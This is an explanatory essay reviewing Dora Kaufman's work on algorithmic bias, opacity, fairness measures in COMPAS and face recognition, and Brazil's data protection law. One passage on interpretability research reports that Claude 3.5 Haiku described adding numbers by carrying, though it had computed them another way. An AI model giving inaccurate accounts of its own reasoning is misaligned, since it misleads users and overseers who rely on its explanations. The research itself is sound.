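# Dora Kaufman on algorithmic bias, data and ethical principles for AI

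## Who Dora Kaufman is and how she describes AI

Dora Kaufman is a Brazilian researcher who writes about the ethical and social effects of artificial intelligence (AI). She teaches in the graduate programme in Intelligence Technologies and Digital Design at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo (PUC-SP). She earned her doctorate in digital media at the University of São Paulo's School of Communications and Arts, with a period at the Sorbonne in Paris. She is a senior fellow at CEBRI, a Brazilian international relations think tank, whose profile *Dora Kaufman* also lists two postdoctoral fellowships, one at COPPE, the engineering institute of the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. She relies on computer scientists for technical matters. A 2021 footnote credits Davi Geiger of New York University as her mentor on AI, and the computer scientist Fabio Cozman is the first author of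 one of her main articles.

Much of her writing is for the general public. She has a column in the business magazine *Época Negócios* and contributes to the newspapers *O Globo* and *Valor Econômico*. Her 2022 book *Desmistificando a inteligência artificial* ("Demystifying Artificial Intelligence") collects about seventy short chapters on subjects from the labour market to covid-19, with a preface by Cozman and an afterword by Geiger. One chapter title, "Artificial intelligence is not intelligent, it is pure statistics", is typical of her tone.

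Her academic case rests mainly on four articles. In *Inteligência Artificial e os desafios éticos*, Kaufman (2021) argued that general ethical principles give AI developers little they can use. In *Viés no aprendizado de máquina em sistemas de inteligência artificial*, Cozman and Kaufman (2022) traced bias to several stages of building a system, whereas most discussion blames only skewed data. They also judged many of the proposed remedies impractical. In *Externalidades negativas da inteligência artificial*, Kaufman, Junquilho and Reis (2023) examined three rights (to an explanation, to non-discrimination and to privacy) in light of AI's technical limits, and concluded that those limits prevent full compliance with the law. In *Logic and foundations of artificial intelligence and society's reactions to maximize benefits*, Kaufman (2024) surveyed what society can do about the harm and argued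 that regulation is necessary but will not suffice without standards, audits and international agreements. She usually calls such harm a "negative externality", the economists' term for a cost that falls on people outside a transaction, but she applies it to any damage that the use of an AI system does to people or to society.

### The technique behind her arguments

Nearly everything Kaufman says about AI concerns one technique, the deep neural network. Early AI researchers tried to write rules for tasks that people do by intuition, such as recognising a face, but had limited success because nobody can spell the rules out. A rule for recognising a red car, for example, would have to allow for pixels that are close to black at night and an outline that changes with the angle of view. Machine learning replaces such rules with examples. Cozman and Kaufman use a textbook definition, in which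 a program learns if its performance at some class of tasks, by a stated measure, improves with experience.

Cozman and Kaufman give the example of a network that tells cats from dogs in photographs. The input is a long list of numbers that describe the pixels. The first layer multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the products and passes the results to a second layer, which does the same with its own weights, and so on to the output. Layer *k* receives the values *h*ₖ₋₁ and computes *h*ₖ = *f*(*W*ₖ*h*ₖ₋₁ + *b*ₖ), where *W*ₖ holds the weights, *b*ₖ holds other learned constants and *f* is a simple non-linear function. Cozman and Kaufman mention only the weighted sums, but without *f* a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. The last layer produces a score for "cat" and a score for "dog", which users commonly read as probabilities.

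The network starts with arbitrary weights. During training, a program compares the network's answers with the correct labels and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this over thousands or millions of pictures. The developers then freeze the weights and use the network. The layers nearer the output supposedly represent more abstract features than the early ones, but people do not know what the layers really represent. Cozman and Kaufman locate the problem of opacity in this lack of knowledge.

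The technique became dominant because of its accuracy. In 2012 a network called AlexNet won the ImageNet challenge, a yearly image-recognition contest, and cut the error rate from 26.1% to 15.3%. Later networks brought it down to 3.6%, about the human level. These figures count an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses, so they slightly overstate its accuracy, but the fall in errors is real. Kaufman attributes it to larger data sets and more computing power.

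Even so, an error rate of 3.6% means the network gets about one picture in twenty-eight wrong, and a user cannot know from the average which one. A network generalises from a sample, so its results are probable, never certain. Kaufman calls this "inconclusive evidence", a phrase she takes from the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues. For example, a network trained on tumour scans can indicate that a new scan resembles the cancerous ones, but it cannot establish whether the patient has cancer.

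The result also depends on developers, who decide what problem the system should solve, which measurable variables will represent it, where the data come from and how many layers the network has. Any of these choices can introduce bias. In 2024 Kaufman added that the field has no theory and advances by experiment, so nobody can predict accurately how a model will behave. That is a little too strong, because developers can often forecast a model's average error from its size and the amount of data. But this forecast doesn't tell them which particular mistakes the model will make, and those are what matter to the people harmed by its decisions.

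Kaufman and colleagues distinguish predictive from generative AI. A predictive model scores or classifies a case, for instance by estimating the chance that a borrower will repay or that a prisoner will reoffend. A generative model produces new text, images or sound. In 2024 Kaufman described language models such as ChatGPT as finding patterns in enormous amounts of text and using them to guess the next word, with no grasp of what the words refer to. Both kinds of AI run on deep neural networks, and language models also make predictions, about words. In practice, the two kinds differ in who is harmed. Predictive systems sort people who may not know that the system exists, and almost all of Kaufman's cases of discrimination and unexplained decisions involve such systems, used in areas such as face recognition, hiring and parole. Her worries about generative AI are plagiarism, disputed authorship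 and disinformation.

### Two kinds of ethical problem

Kaufman adopts the American philosopher S. Matthew Liao's division of AI's ethical problems into those that arise because it works well and those that arise from its limits. Liao calls the first group "human vulnerabilities". Companies extract knowledge about their users that nobody had before and use it to steer their behaviour, face recognition makes mass surveillance cheap, forged voices and videos pass for real ones, and faster and cheaper systems take over people's jobs. He calls the second group vulnerabilities in machine learning, above all bias and opacity. Kaufman states that her 2021 article is about the limits.

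The distinction matters because the remedies can conflict. Making a face recogniser more accurate for dark-skinned women reduces its bias, but it also gives the police a better tool for tracking them, which people who object to surveillance will not welcome. Kaufman has addressed problems on both sides of Liao's distinction. In the 2023 article, she and her co-authors add privacy to bias and opacity, and remark that the threat to privacy has less to do with how networks function than with where the personal data come from.

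Another view that recurs throughout this work is that the gravity of an error depends on the field of use. A bad recommendation on a film-streaming service wastes a viewer's evening, while a bad recommendation of a medical procedure may do a patient much more harm. Kaufman contrasted streaming with health, surveillance and education in 2021, and the streaming example appears again in 2023. On this view, rules should depend on how a system is used rather than on its technique. Cozman and Kaufman accordingly approve of the European Commission's plan to class AI systems by risk, and want regulators to concentrate on the most dangerous uses. The 2024 article adds that later modifications can turn a low-risk system into a high-risk one, so a class assigned once may not stay right.

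The other view is that AI should be a partner to human experts. The 2021 article describes automated predictions as inputs to a decision and calls them "não soberanas" (not sovereign). Like Cédric Villani, the mathematician who led a task force on France's AI strategy, Kaufman asks that a human be responsible at every stage. Cozman and Kaufman repeat this advice because, they write, perhaps the greatest mistake in using AI is to believe its "promise of objectivity", as if a calculation were neutral because a machine performs it. A year earlier, Kaufman was more hopeful, writing that AI might allow fairer and more objective decisions, free of human bias, provided that developers dealt with the harms first.

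Partnership with AI is demanding for the human. A doctor who cannot see why a neural network flagged a scan can check the result only by reading the scan herself, and on a busy day she may not do so. Kaufman's answer is that users, and managers in particular, should learn the basic logic of these systems. That would help them to be skeptical of results in general, but it is less clear that it would help them to tell which results to distrust.

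### Capability, and the essay of 2025

In 2024 Kaufman wrote that generative models were "still in the experimentation phase", that AI remained far from human cognitive capacity, and that there was no scientific evidence it would reach that level. Since then generative AI has become an everyday tool, and more than a billion people now use AI. By late 2026 the best models could often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and had proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades.

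Her reason for doubt came from *The Book of Why* (2018), by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie. Data alone can show that patients who took a drug recovered faster, but not why. If a patient took the drug and died a month later, judging whether the drug killed him requires imagining what would have happened if he had not taken it. Pearl calls this counterfactual reasoning, and Kaufman held that current AI could not do it.

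She took the point further in "Entre utopias, distopias e o que realmente importa" ("Between utopias, dystopias and what really matters"), an essay in Fundação Itaú's *Futuros possíveis* (2025), a special issue of the *Stanford Social Innovation Review Brasil*. She argues that neural networks find correlations, whereas human reasoning involves search, hypotheses, causes and the comparison of scenarios. She therefore sees the present danger as people wrongly supposing that AI surpasses human intelligence and handing over critical decisions without thinking.

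Two of her own examples do not fit this description well. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with moves no human had played, combined neural networks with the kind of search she finds missing. DeepSeek R1, which she lists among the models that do not reason as people do, was trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. She describes a limit of neural networks on their own more than of the systems engineers build around them. The case for partnership would now be hard to defend if it depended on machines being incapable.

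It need not depend on that, and Kaufman seems to have recognized this. In a newspaper column in early 2026, she considered systems that might come to understand causes and simulate possible futures. She concluded that such progress would make explanation, regulation and governance more important, since a manager would have to trust a simulation whose assumptions were at least as obscure as those of today's models. This is a better argument than the one based on what AI cannot do, and it will still apply as new models appear.

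The 2025 essay also changes her account of opacity. She observes that people are opaque too, because intuition, emotion and the unconscious influence their decisions, and that companies hide behind trade secrets. She then distinguishes how an AI system is produced from how the network inside it operates. People can explain the choices they make at each step of production, but the network's weights are hard to explain. So a company cannot use the black box as an excuse for not explaining why it picked a certain data set.

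Kaufman spends much of the essay on what AI is. She reviews thirteen definitions and finds them vague, mostly because they rely on the word "intelligence", which has no agreed meaning. She says the name was chosen partly for its appeal, since John McCarthy, who organised the founding conference of 1956, had first used "automata studies", which drew little attention. Her account of the European AI Act's definition is out of date, because she quotes a list of techniques from the 2021 draft that legislators dropped from the final law. She proposes to define AI by the task, so that a system counts as AI when it replaces an action that calls for a human decision. This would include a simple scoring formula that a bank uses to refuse loans. That may be an advantage for a regulator, since the formula's simplicity doesn't help a refused customer. But her earlier arguments rest on the peculiarities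 of deep neural networks, and they fit less well with a definition that includes simple formulas, which can discriminate but which anyone can read.

Kaufman dismisses existential risk, the idea that AI might destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. She argues that the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord are speculating about a future superintelligence for which no scientific evidence exists. She is right that the 2016 survey of researchers Ord relies on had a response rate of only 21%, but she misreports its result. She writes that half of the respondents expected human-level AI within 45 years, whereas the survey reported a combined forecast of a 50% chance by then. Her argument is also weaker than she intends, because a lack of evidence that machines will reach superintelligence is not evidence that they won't, and progress since she wrote makes it harder to maintain that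 such evidence is lacking.

She would rather discuss democracy, and here the essay moves well into Liao's first kind of problem. AI could bring citizens closer to their representatives. It also produces convincing fakes and gives each user a different selection of the facts, so people now disagree about what the problem is as well as how to solve it. Kaufman cites a January 2025 report in which 40% of respondents trusted the media, ranging from 69% in Finland to 23% in Greece and Hungary. Those figures are weak support for blaming AI, since Finns and Hungarians use much the same platforms. She also concedes that the American media began to fragment before the digital era.

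However, the argument complicates her streaming example. One poor recommendation does little harm, but millions of recommendations that together determine what the public accepts as fact may do serious damage. A regulator who ranks uses by harm to individuals would miss this damage, because no single user could point to an injury. By the time the damage is visible, it may be hard to undo. Kaufman takes this last point from David Collingridge, who wrote in 1980 that a technology's effects become evident only once it is widely used, and that by then society finds it difficult to control.

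## Where bias enters an AI system

The word "bias" has two meanings in this debate. Statistical bias is a systematic error in a model's results, which can arise when the model generalises from a sample to new cases. Discriminatory bias systematically disadvantages a group of people, for example by gender or ethnicity. Either can occur without the other. A credit model that overestimates every applicant's risk by the same amount is statistically biased but favours no group. A hiring model can discriminate without statistical bias if it accurately predicts whom a sexist manager would hire. Kaufman and colleagues nonetheless treat "statistical bias" and "algorithmic discrimination" as synonyms.

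They also list variance as a source of bias. Variance is how much a model's results change when developers train it on a different sample. Strictly speaking, it is a separate kind of error from bias because it has no consistent direction, but it can still harm minorities. A model trained on data from only a few members of a group will make erratic predictions about that group.

Cozman and Kaufman argue that people are wrong to blame bias on the data alone. Bias can enter before anyone collects data, when developers choose which attributes the model will consider. In 2019 the journalist Karen Hao wrote that bias can arise when developers frame the problem, collect the data or prepare it. Cozman and Kaufman extend her list to five sources. Their main claim matters in practice because if data were the only source, a company could cure bias by collecting better data.

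### The five sources

Bias can begin with data that covers some people better than others. People in rich countries have more access to social networks, so pictures of light-skinned people are over-represented online. Researchers often fail to record sex, or treat men as the standard human. Cozman and Kaufman cite the writer Caroline Criado Perez, who reports that women in England are 50% more likely to get a wrong diagnosis after a heart attack, because heart studies have mostly examined men. Kaufman had earlier pointed out that at the end of March 2020, only six of the twenty countries worst hit by covid-19 published figures by sex. Neither case involves an AI system, but a model trained on such records would have the same gaps, and developers could not easily fill them later because nobody recorded the information.

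Bias can also enter through developers' choices, such as which variables will represent the problem. Cozman and Kaufman give no example, although their general claim depends on this source of bias more than on any other. Suppose a hospital wants to find the patients who most need extra care but has no direct measure of need, so its developers train a model to predict spending. Patients who cannot afford treatment spend little, and the model ranks them as healthy. This error comes from using spending to represent need, and it can occur even if the hospital's records are complete and correct and the model predicts spending very well. Cozman and Kaufman cite an Alan Turing Institute report that blames complacency among developers, who mostly belong to the dominant group and do not suffer from the results.

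The most familiar source of bias is the composition of the dataset. In 2007, a team at the University of Massachusetts Amherst assembled Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of news photographs. In 2014, Hu Han and Anil Jain of Michigan State University found that more than 77% of the images showed men. The collection had 530 pictures of George W. Bush, more than twice as many as it had of all dark-skinned women combined. Its managers did not post a warning about under-represented groups until 2019.

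In 2015 the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies released IJB-A, a set of face images that supposedly reflected the diversity of the population. Both of Kaufman's co-written articles report that 75% of the images showed men, 80% light-skinned men and 4.4% dark-skinned women. If these are shares of the whole set, they can't be right, because light-skinned men can't outnumber men. The figures come from *Gender Shades*, by the computer scientists Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), where 79.6% is the share of light-skinned people of both sexes. Light-skinned men would then make up about 59%. The articles' figure of 83% light-skinned men in Labeled Faces in the Wild is probably the same mistake. Both datasets are imbalanced, but less than the articles report.

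Labelling is a source of bias because somebody has to decide what each picture shows. ImageNet, the dataset behind the contest that AlexNet won, has about 14 million images in more than 20,000 categories. Low-paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform labelled most of the images by hand. For a decade it had 2,832 subcategories of "person", some of which concerned character or even morality, which no photograph can show. The category "chief executive" had 1,614 images, mostly of men. In 2019 the artist Trevor Paglen, the researcher Kate Crawford and the technologist Leif Ryge built ImageNet Roulette, an app that gave each user's photograph one of ImageNet's labels for people. The app made the problem public, but it was an art project trained to expose those labels. The contest itself used 1,000 categories, hardly any of them for people, so the app does not show that commercial systems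 had learned the offensive ones.

A missing label can also do harm. According to the Alan Turing Institute report, none of the ten largest face datasets recorded skin type, so developers who used them could not easily tell when a model did worse on dark skin.

The last of the five sources of bias is training data that suits one task but not another. Cozman and Kaufman's example is COMPAS, an American system that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, but they do not explain what the new task was. Instead, they note that in 2018 black Americans were 33% of sentenced prisoners but 12% of adults. That disparity reflects social inequality in the data, which could happen without any change of task. They could have made a better argument from the system's name, Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. The name suggests a tool for managing people already convicted,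 yet Broward County in Florida uses it mainly to decide whom to detain before trial.

### Amazon and Google Photos

In 2014 Amazon introduced a system to screen job applicants, trained on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. The company noticed in 2015 that the system favoured men and abandoned it in early 2017. Cozman and Kaufman call this historical bias. The data represented the past accurately, so more CVs from the same years would not have helped. The developers had chosen to treat past applications as a good guide to future merit, so the bias came from their choices as much as from the data.

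In the other case, in June 2015, Jacky Alciné, a Haitian-American who worked in technology, found that Google Photos had captioned about 70 pictures of him and a friend, both dark-skinned, as "Gorillas". Google removed the label. In 2018 *Wired* found that it was still switched off, so the service did not recognise actual gorillas. Kaufman and colleagues object to the press's phrase "racist algorithm" and attribute the bias to the training data, which they say consisted mostly of pictures of light-skinned men.

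This does not strictly contradict the general claim, since bias has five possible sources but may come from only one of them in a given case. But Cozman and Kaufman warn against this kind of explanation, and Kaufman and colleagues offer no evidence that rules out the other sources. Google's developers had also chosen to offer "gorilla" as a caption for personal photographs, and evidently had not tested the service well enough on dark-skinned users. The company changed the labels to remedy the problem.

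### Face analysis and face recognition

For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru built a new set of faces balanced by gender and skin type, using a dermatologists' scale to classify the skin. They then tested three commercial programs that guess whether a face is male or female. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Cozman and Kaufman report this as an error rate "on average" 35% higher for dark-skinned women. But 34.7% was the worst error rate, not an average or a relative increase. It is more than forty times 0.8%, so their wording greatly understates the gap. They also say the results show under-representation in the training data. That is plausible, but Buolamwini and Gebru tested finished products from outside, and a product's errors alone cannot establish what data it was trained on.

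Guessing a person's gender is a different task from recognising who the person is. A face recognition algorithm turns each photograph into a list of numbers and calculates a similarity score for two lists. If the score reaches a threshold set by the system's owner, the system reports a match. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two pictures of the same person.

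The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested face recognition on a much larger scale. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, taken from police mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. False negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than 3, but false positive rates often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100. On the application photographs, false positives were most common for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. They were also more common for children and the elderly, and two to five times more common for women than for men.

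Kaufman's 2021 summary correctly reports the scale of the test but says the algorithms misidentified Asians and African Americans up to 100 times more often than white men. The factor of 100 came from comparisons between countries of birth and applied only to false positives, but in the mugshots black people had the lowest rate of false negatives. Several developers supplied search algorithms with no detectable difference in false positives between groups, and a number of Chinese algorithms had low false positive rates on East Asian faces. Grother and colleagues did not investigate causes, but the Chinese results suggest that training data matter a great deal.

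The gaps have persisted despite large gains in accuracy. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, an ongoing set of results with tables last updated in March 2025, compares each algorithm's best and worst false match rates across five regions, five age groups and both sexes. Grother (2026) reported in the June talk *Face Recognition* that false match rates still depended on demographics for most of the algorithms developers had submitted. In one example, a search for an East Asian woman produced a false match about once in 16 attempts, compared with roughly once in 1,300 for an Eastern European man.

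Grother also showed how errors add up as a system makes more comparisons. If a casino compares each visitor with 500 banned cheats, and each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, an innocent visitor has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being matched with somebody. With 10,000 visitors a day, the casino will wrongly match about five of them. If the false match rate were ten times higher for one group, its members would be stopped ten times as often. The number of errors therefore depends on who is in the database and whom the operator searches for, as well as on the algorithm.

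The five sources concern how a system is built rather than how people use it, so none quite covers these decisions. Cozman and Kaufman observe that street cameras capture faces at worse angles and in worse light than the training photographs. Kaufman and colleagues come closer when they cite Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 divided bias into pre-existing, technical and emergent, the last of which appears in the context of use. An operator who raises the threshold, or refuses to act on a match without other evidence, can prevent some of the harm without changing the model. Operators have not always taken such care. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, from the Federation of American Scientists, counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for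 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

Nearly all the cases in these articles are American or British. The part on bias in Kaufman's 2022 book includes a chapter on the number of cameras in London and Beijing, but none of that part's chapter titles mentions a Brazilian case. In Brazil in 2019, the Rede de Observatórios da Segurança, a network that monitors public security, counted 151 arrests based on facial recognition in four states. Where the network could establish race, about 90% of those arrested were black, although black and mixed-race people together make up only a little over half of the country's population. This is troubling, but it does not measure the algorithms' errors. The police choose where to put the cameras and whose faces go on the wanted list, and even a perfectly accurate algorithm would reproduce those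 choices.

### COMPAS and the conflict between measures of fairness

In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica accused COMPAS of bias against black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that its reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. (Cozman and Kaufman call all 18,000 "convicts".) For the main comparison, the reporters used 7,214 people whom they could follow for two years. They counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest as reoffending.

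ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had given a medium or high score to 44.85% of black defendants and 23.45% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 27.99% of black defendants and 47.72% of white defendants as low risk. Cozman and Kaufman report the results in roughly these terms, then describe them as a discovery of bias in COMPAS's dataset, although ProPublica had measured the errors in the scores without examining the data behind the formula.

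The developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), rejected the accusation. Its *Response to ProPublica* objects that the newsroom's statistics ignored the different rates at which the two groups reoffend, and claims "accuracy equity and predictive parity". Predictive parity means that a high score is right equally often for both groups. ProPublica's own figures are close to parity, since 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants with a medium or high score reoffended. Cozman and Kaufman do not mention Equivant's reply.

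Both sides can be right about the numbers, as an invented example shows. A system assesses 100 people in each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People the system flags | 50 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 40 | 16 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Share of reoffenders the system misses | 20% | 20% |
| Share of non-reoffenders it wrongly flags | 10 of 50, or 20% | 4 of 80, or 5% |

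A flag means the same thing in both groups, yet an innocent member of group A is four times as likely to get one. This isn't a peculiarity of the numbers. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *t* the share of reoffenders whom the system flags, and *v* the share of flags that are correct. The system correctly flags *pt* of the group, so it must flag *pt*/*v* in all, of which *pt*(1 − *v*)/*v* are mistakes. Dividing the mistakes by the share who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

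false positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × *t*

If *t* and *v* are the same for both groups and *p* is not, the false positive rates must differ, unless the system makes no false positives or catches nobody. To bring group A's rate down to 5%, the court would have to make A's flags right 94% of the time, catch only 20% of A's reoffenders instead of 80%, or do some of both. Any of these changes would make the groups unequal on another measure. Fairness has several mathematical definitions, and a system often cannot satisfy them all at once. Kaufman wrote in 2021 that nobody knows how to express principles such as justice in mathematical terms. COMPAS suggests a different difficulty, that people can express fairness mathematically in several ways and must choose among them.

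In ProPublica's data, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the conflict was unavoidable. Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that these rates are too high because ProPublica kept reoffenders in its two-year dataset whom it should have excluded. Correcting this lowers the overall rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. It also lowers the share of flags that were correct, but hardly changes the false positive rates, which are calculated only from people who did not reoffend.

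A more basic problem is that both sides used arrests to represent crime. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, arrest records will exaggerate the difference between the groups, and a score that predicts arrests equally well for both may still overstate the danger that black defendants pose. This bias comes from the developers' choice of what to predict, and it supports Cozman and Kaufman's general claim better than the explanation they give.

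Cozman and Kaufman's article is about deep neural networks, but COMPAS does not appear to be one. It dates from about 1998, long before such networks became practical, and Northpointe has said that the score depends linearly on age, as in a simple weighted sum. COMPAS also does not use race as an input. ProPublica reported that the scores come from 137 questions, none of them about race, though some of the answers may be associated with it. Cozman and Kaufman call ethnicity the model's "sensitive variable", which a reader could easily take to mean an input.

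The exact formula is a trade secret. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, a study that tried to reconstruct parts of it from public data, found that the score did not seem to depend linearly on age. After accounting for age, the researchers saw no need to assume that the score depended on race. They also found signs that officials often miscalculate the scores, which would be another source of error, unrelated to the model's training.

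### What the detection tools can find

Cozman and Kaufman discuss three tools for finding bias. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, estimates how much each attribute contributed to a prediction. It uses a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Suppose a bank's model gives an average credit score of 50. It would give one applicant 60 based on income alone, 40 based on postcode alone and 45 based on both. Income adds 10 points if it is considered first and 5 if it is considered after the postcode, so SHAP credits it with the average, 7.5. The postcode subtracts 10 points if it is considered first and 15 if it is considered second, an average of 12.5. The two contributions add up to −5, the difference between this applicant's score and the average. With more attributes, SHAP averages over every possible order, or approximates that average.

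This would show an auditor that the postcode lowered the applicant's score by 12.5 points, but not whether the postcode was a proxy for race or whether the bank was entitled to use it.

Google's What-If Tool lets developers change one attribute of a case to see how the prediction changes, and compare results across groups. IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) calculates various measures of fairness and offers ways to reduce disparities by reweighting the training data, changing how the model is trained or adjusting its results. Both tools can show the conflict in the table above, but a person must decide which inequality is worse. Both also need data on group membership, which many datasets lack. Changing one attribute at a time can also mislead developers. Race is not an input to COMPAS, so a developer who changed a defendant's race in its records would see no change in the score and might wrongly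 conclude that the score was unbiased.

Cozman and Kaufman admit that these techniques are imperfect and that no consistent benchmark exists for comparing them. Outsiders can find that a proprietary system makes more mistakes about one group than another without its owner's consent, so Cozman and Kaufman are too pessimistic when they write that auditing one requires that consent. ProPublica audited a system with a public records request, and Buolamwini and Gebru audited commercial products by running photographs through them. To find out which of the five sources is responsible, outsiders usually need the training data and the model, which require the owner's cooperation or a law that compels it.

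## Opacity, responsibility and the rights in Brazil's data protection law

Brazil's general data protection law of 2018, the Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados (LGPD), can compel some of this cooperation. Kaufman and colleagues conclude that full compliance is not always possible, because Brazilian law recognises the rights to an explanation, to non-discrimination and to privacy, and deep neural networks have limits that obstruct these rights, whatever the intentions of the people who build and use them. They add that developers can reduce the risk when they choose variables and data, when they interpret results, and through later audits.

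The premise about the law is broadly plausible. The 1988 constitution guarantees due process, requires courts to give reasons for their decisions and forbids several kinds of discrimination. When an AI system proposes a judicial decision, a 2020 resolution of the National Council of Justice requires a satisfactory explanation that humans can audit. In 2020 the Supreme Federal Court ruled against an emergency measure that made phone companies share customers' data with the national statistics institute during the pandemic, and it recognised data protection as a fundamental right in itself.

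But the conclusion needs more support. A right conflicts with a technical limit only if it requires something the technique cannot do, so the argument depends on exactly what each right requires. For instance, the duty to give reasons binds courts and public administrators, and applying it to a private bank is a further step. The argument also assumes that the bank uses a deep neural network, though it is not required to.

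### Why a layered model is opaque

Opacity in Kaufman's sense is different from secrecy. The COMPAS formula is a trade secret, but if it is as simple as it appears, a judge who saw it could understand it. The owner of a deep neural network can inspect every weight and still not know why the network rejected a loan application.

A comparison with a simple formula shows why. Suppose a bank calculates a score as *s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ, where each *x* is a fact about the applicant. One more late payment changes the score by a fixed amount, the same for everybody. Now suppose the bank uses a network with a single middle layer:

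*s* = Σⱼ *v*ⱼ *f*(*z*ⱼ), where *z*ⱼ = Σᵢ *w*ⱼᵢ*x*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ

A small change in fact *i* now changes the score at the rate Σⱼ *v*ⱼ*w*ⱼᵢ*f*′(*z*ⱼ). Every *z*ⱼ depends on all the facts about the applicant, so the effect of a late payment varies with her income, her age and everything else in the file, and can change direction. More layers compound the problem, and large networks have billions of weights. Training does not push the network's units to correspond to concepts people use. Kaufman describes a mismatch between optimisation in many dimensions and reasoning on a human scale, and expects it to grow with computing power and data.

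Researchers have since learned to interpret parts of some networks. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic traced the steps by which its model Claude 3.5 Haiku answered particular questions. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model internally represented Texas before it answered Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered Sacramento. But the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The model's own explanations could also be wrong. It described adding 36 and 59 by carrying the one, but it had estimated the rough size of the sum and worked out the last digit separately. In the same month, a Google DeepMind team reported that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a network's activity into readable features, did worse than a much simpler method at detecting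 harmful requests.

Kaufman and colleagues wrote in 2023 that efforts to produce "explainable AI" were not yet effective. That claim is now too sweeping, since the Dallas experiment established a cause inside a large network. But a lender that decides thousands of cases a day would need a method that works on nearly all of them.

### Does accuracy cost transparency?

Kaufman, in 2021 and again with co-authors in 2023, takes from Villani's report the claim that a system becomes less transparent as it becomes more accurate. If so, a hospital or bank that insisted on explanations would have to accept more mistakes.

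Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who also worked on the attempt to reconstruct the COMPAS formula, rejects this as a general rule. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Rudin argued that simple models often predict as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful variables. One example is a set of rules that predicts a new arrest if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward County data. In a 2018 competition to explain black-box predictions of loan default, Rudin's team instead submitted a model that people could read and that was nearly as accurate as the black boxes.

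Rudin also objects to explaining a black box with a simpler model after the fact. Such an explanation must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the black box, the owner could use the explanation instead.

This evidence comes mainly from data in tables. Deep neural networks are far more accurate than simple formulas on photographs, speech and free text, and Kaufman's examples of tumour scans and faces are image tasks. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that show which parts of stored pictures an answer is based on, with little loss of accuracy, but nobody has a readable formula that can do what a large language model does. The trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is therefore real for some tasks and slight or absent for others. It seems weakest for credit and criminal risk scores, where people have the most reason to demand an explanation.

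This weakens the 2023 argument. A lender that could have used a readable model cannot claim that technology prevents it from explaining its decisions. Kaufman and colleagues come close to this point when they write that society must decide whether to use AI for every task and whether high-risk uses are justified. But their list of ways to reduce the risk does not include choosing a simpler model.

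### Whether anyone can answer for an unexplained decision

Kaufman and colleagues begin their discussion of responsibility with Aristotle's view that people are responsible for an action if they control it and know what they are doing. The Belgian philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh adds a responsibility to the people affected by the action. A doctor, for example, must understand a treatment to act responsibly, and must also be able to give the patient reasons for it. Coeckelbergh therefore holds that people must give explanations to other people, and that a machine only has to be transparent enough for its users to do so.

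Kaufman replied in 2021 that this proviso fails. She considered the demand for an explanation legitimate, but argued that transferring the duty to explain from the machine to a person does not help if the network exceeds human understanding.

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that an artificial system can be a moral agent, even without free will or mental states, if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without a stimulus and can change the rules by which it does so. Kaufman and her colleagues instead agree with Coeckelbergh that AI systems are not moral agents, although they act in the world and their actions have moral consequences. Responsibility, on this view, belongs to the humans who develop and use them. In surveying the debate, Kaufman and her colleagues do not separate the question of moral agency from that of moral status. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer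 Yudkowsky, whom they also cite, ask whether a system has moral status, meaning that its interests count for their own sake. These are different questions, because a baby has moral status but is not responsible for anything.

A more serious difficulty is that if responsibility requires knowledge, and nobody can understand the network, the loan officer seems to fail Aristotle's test along with the machine. Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004. Kaufman and colleagues hold that humans cannot understand the network but remain responsible for it, and they don't explain how both can be true.

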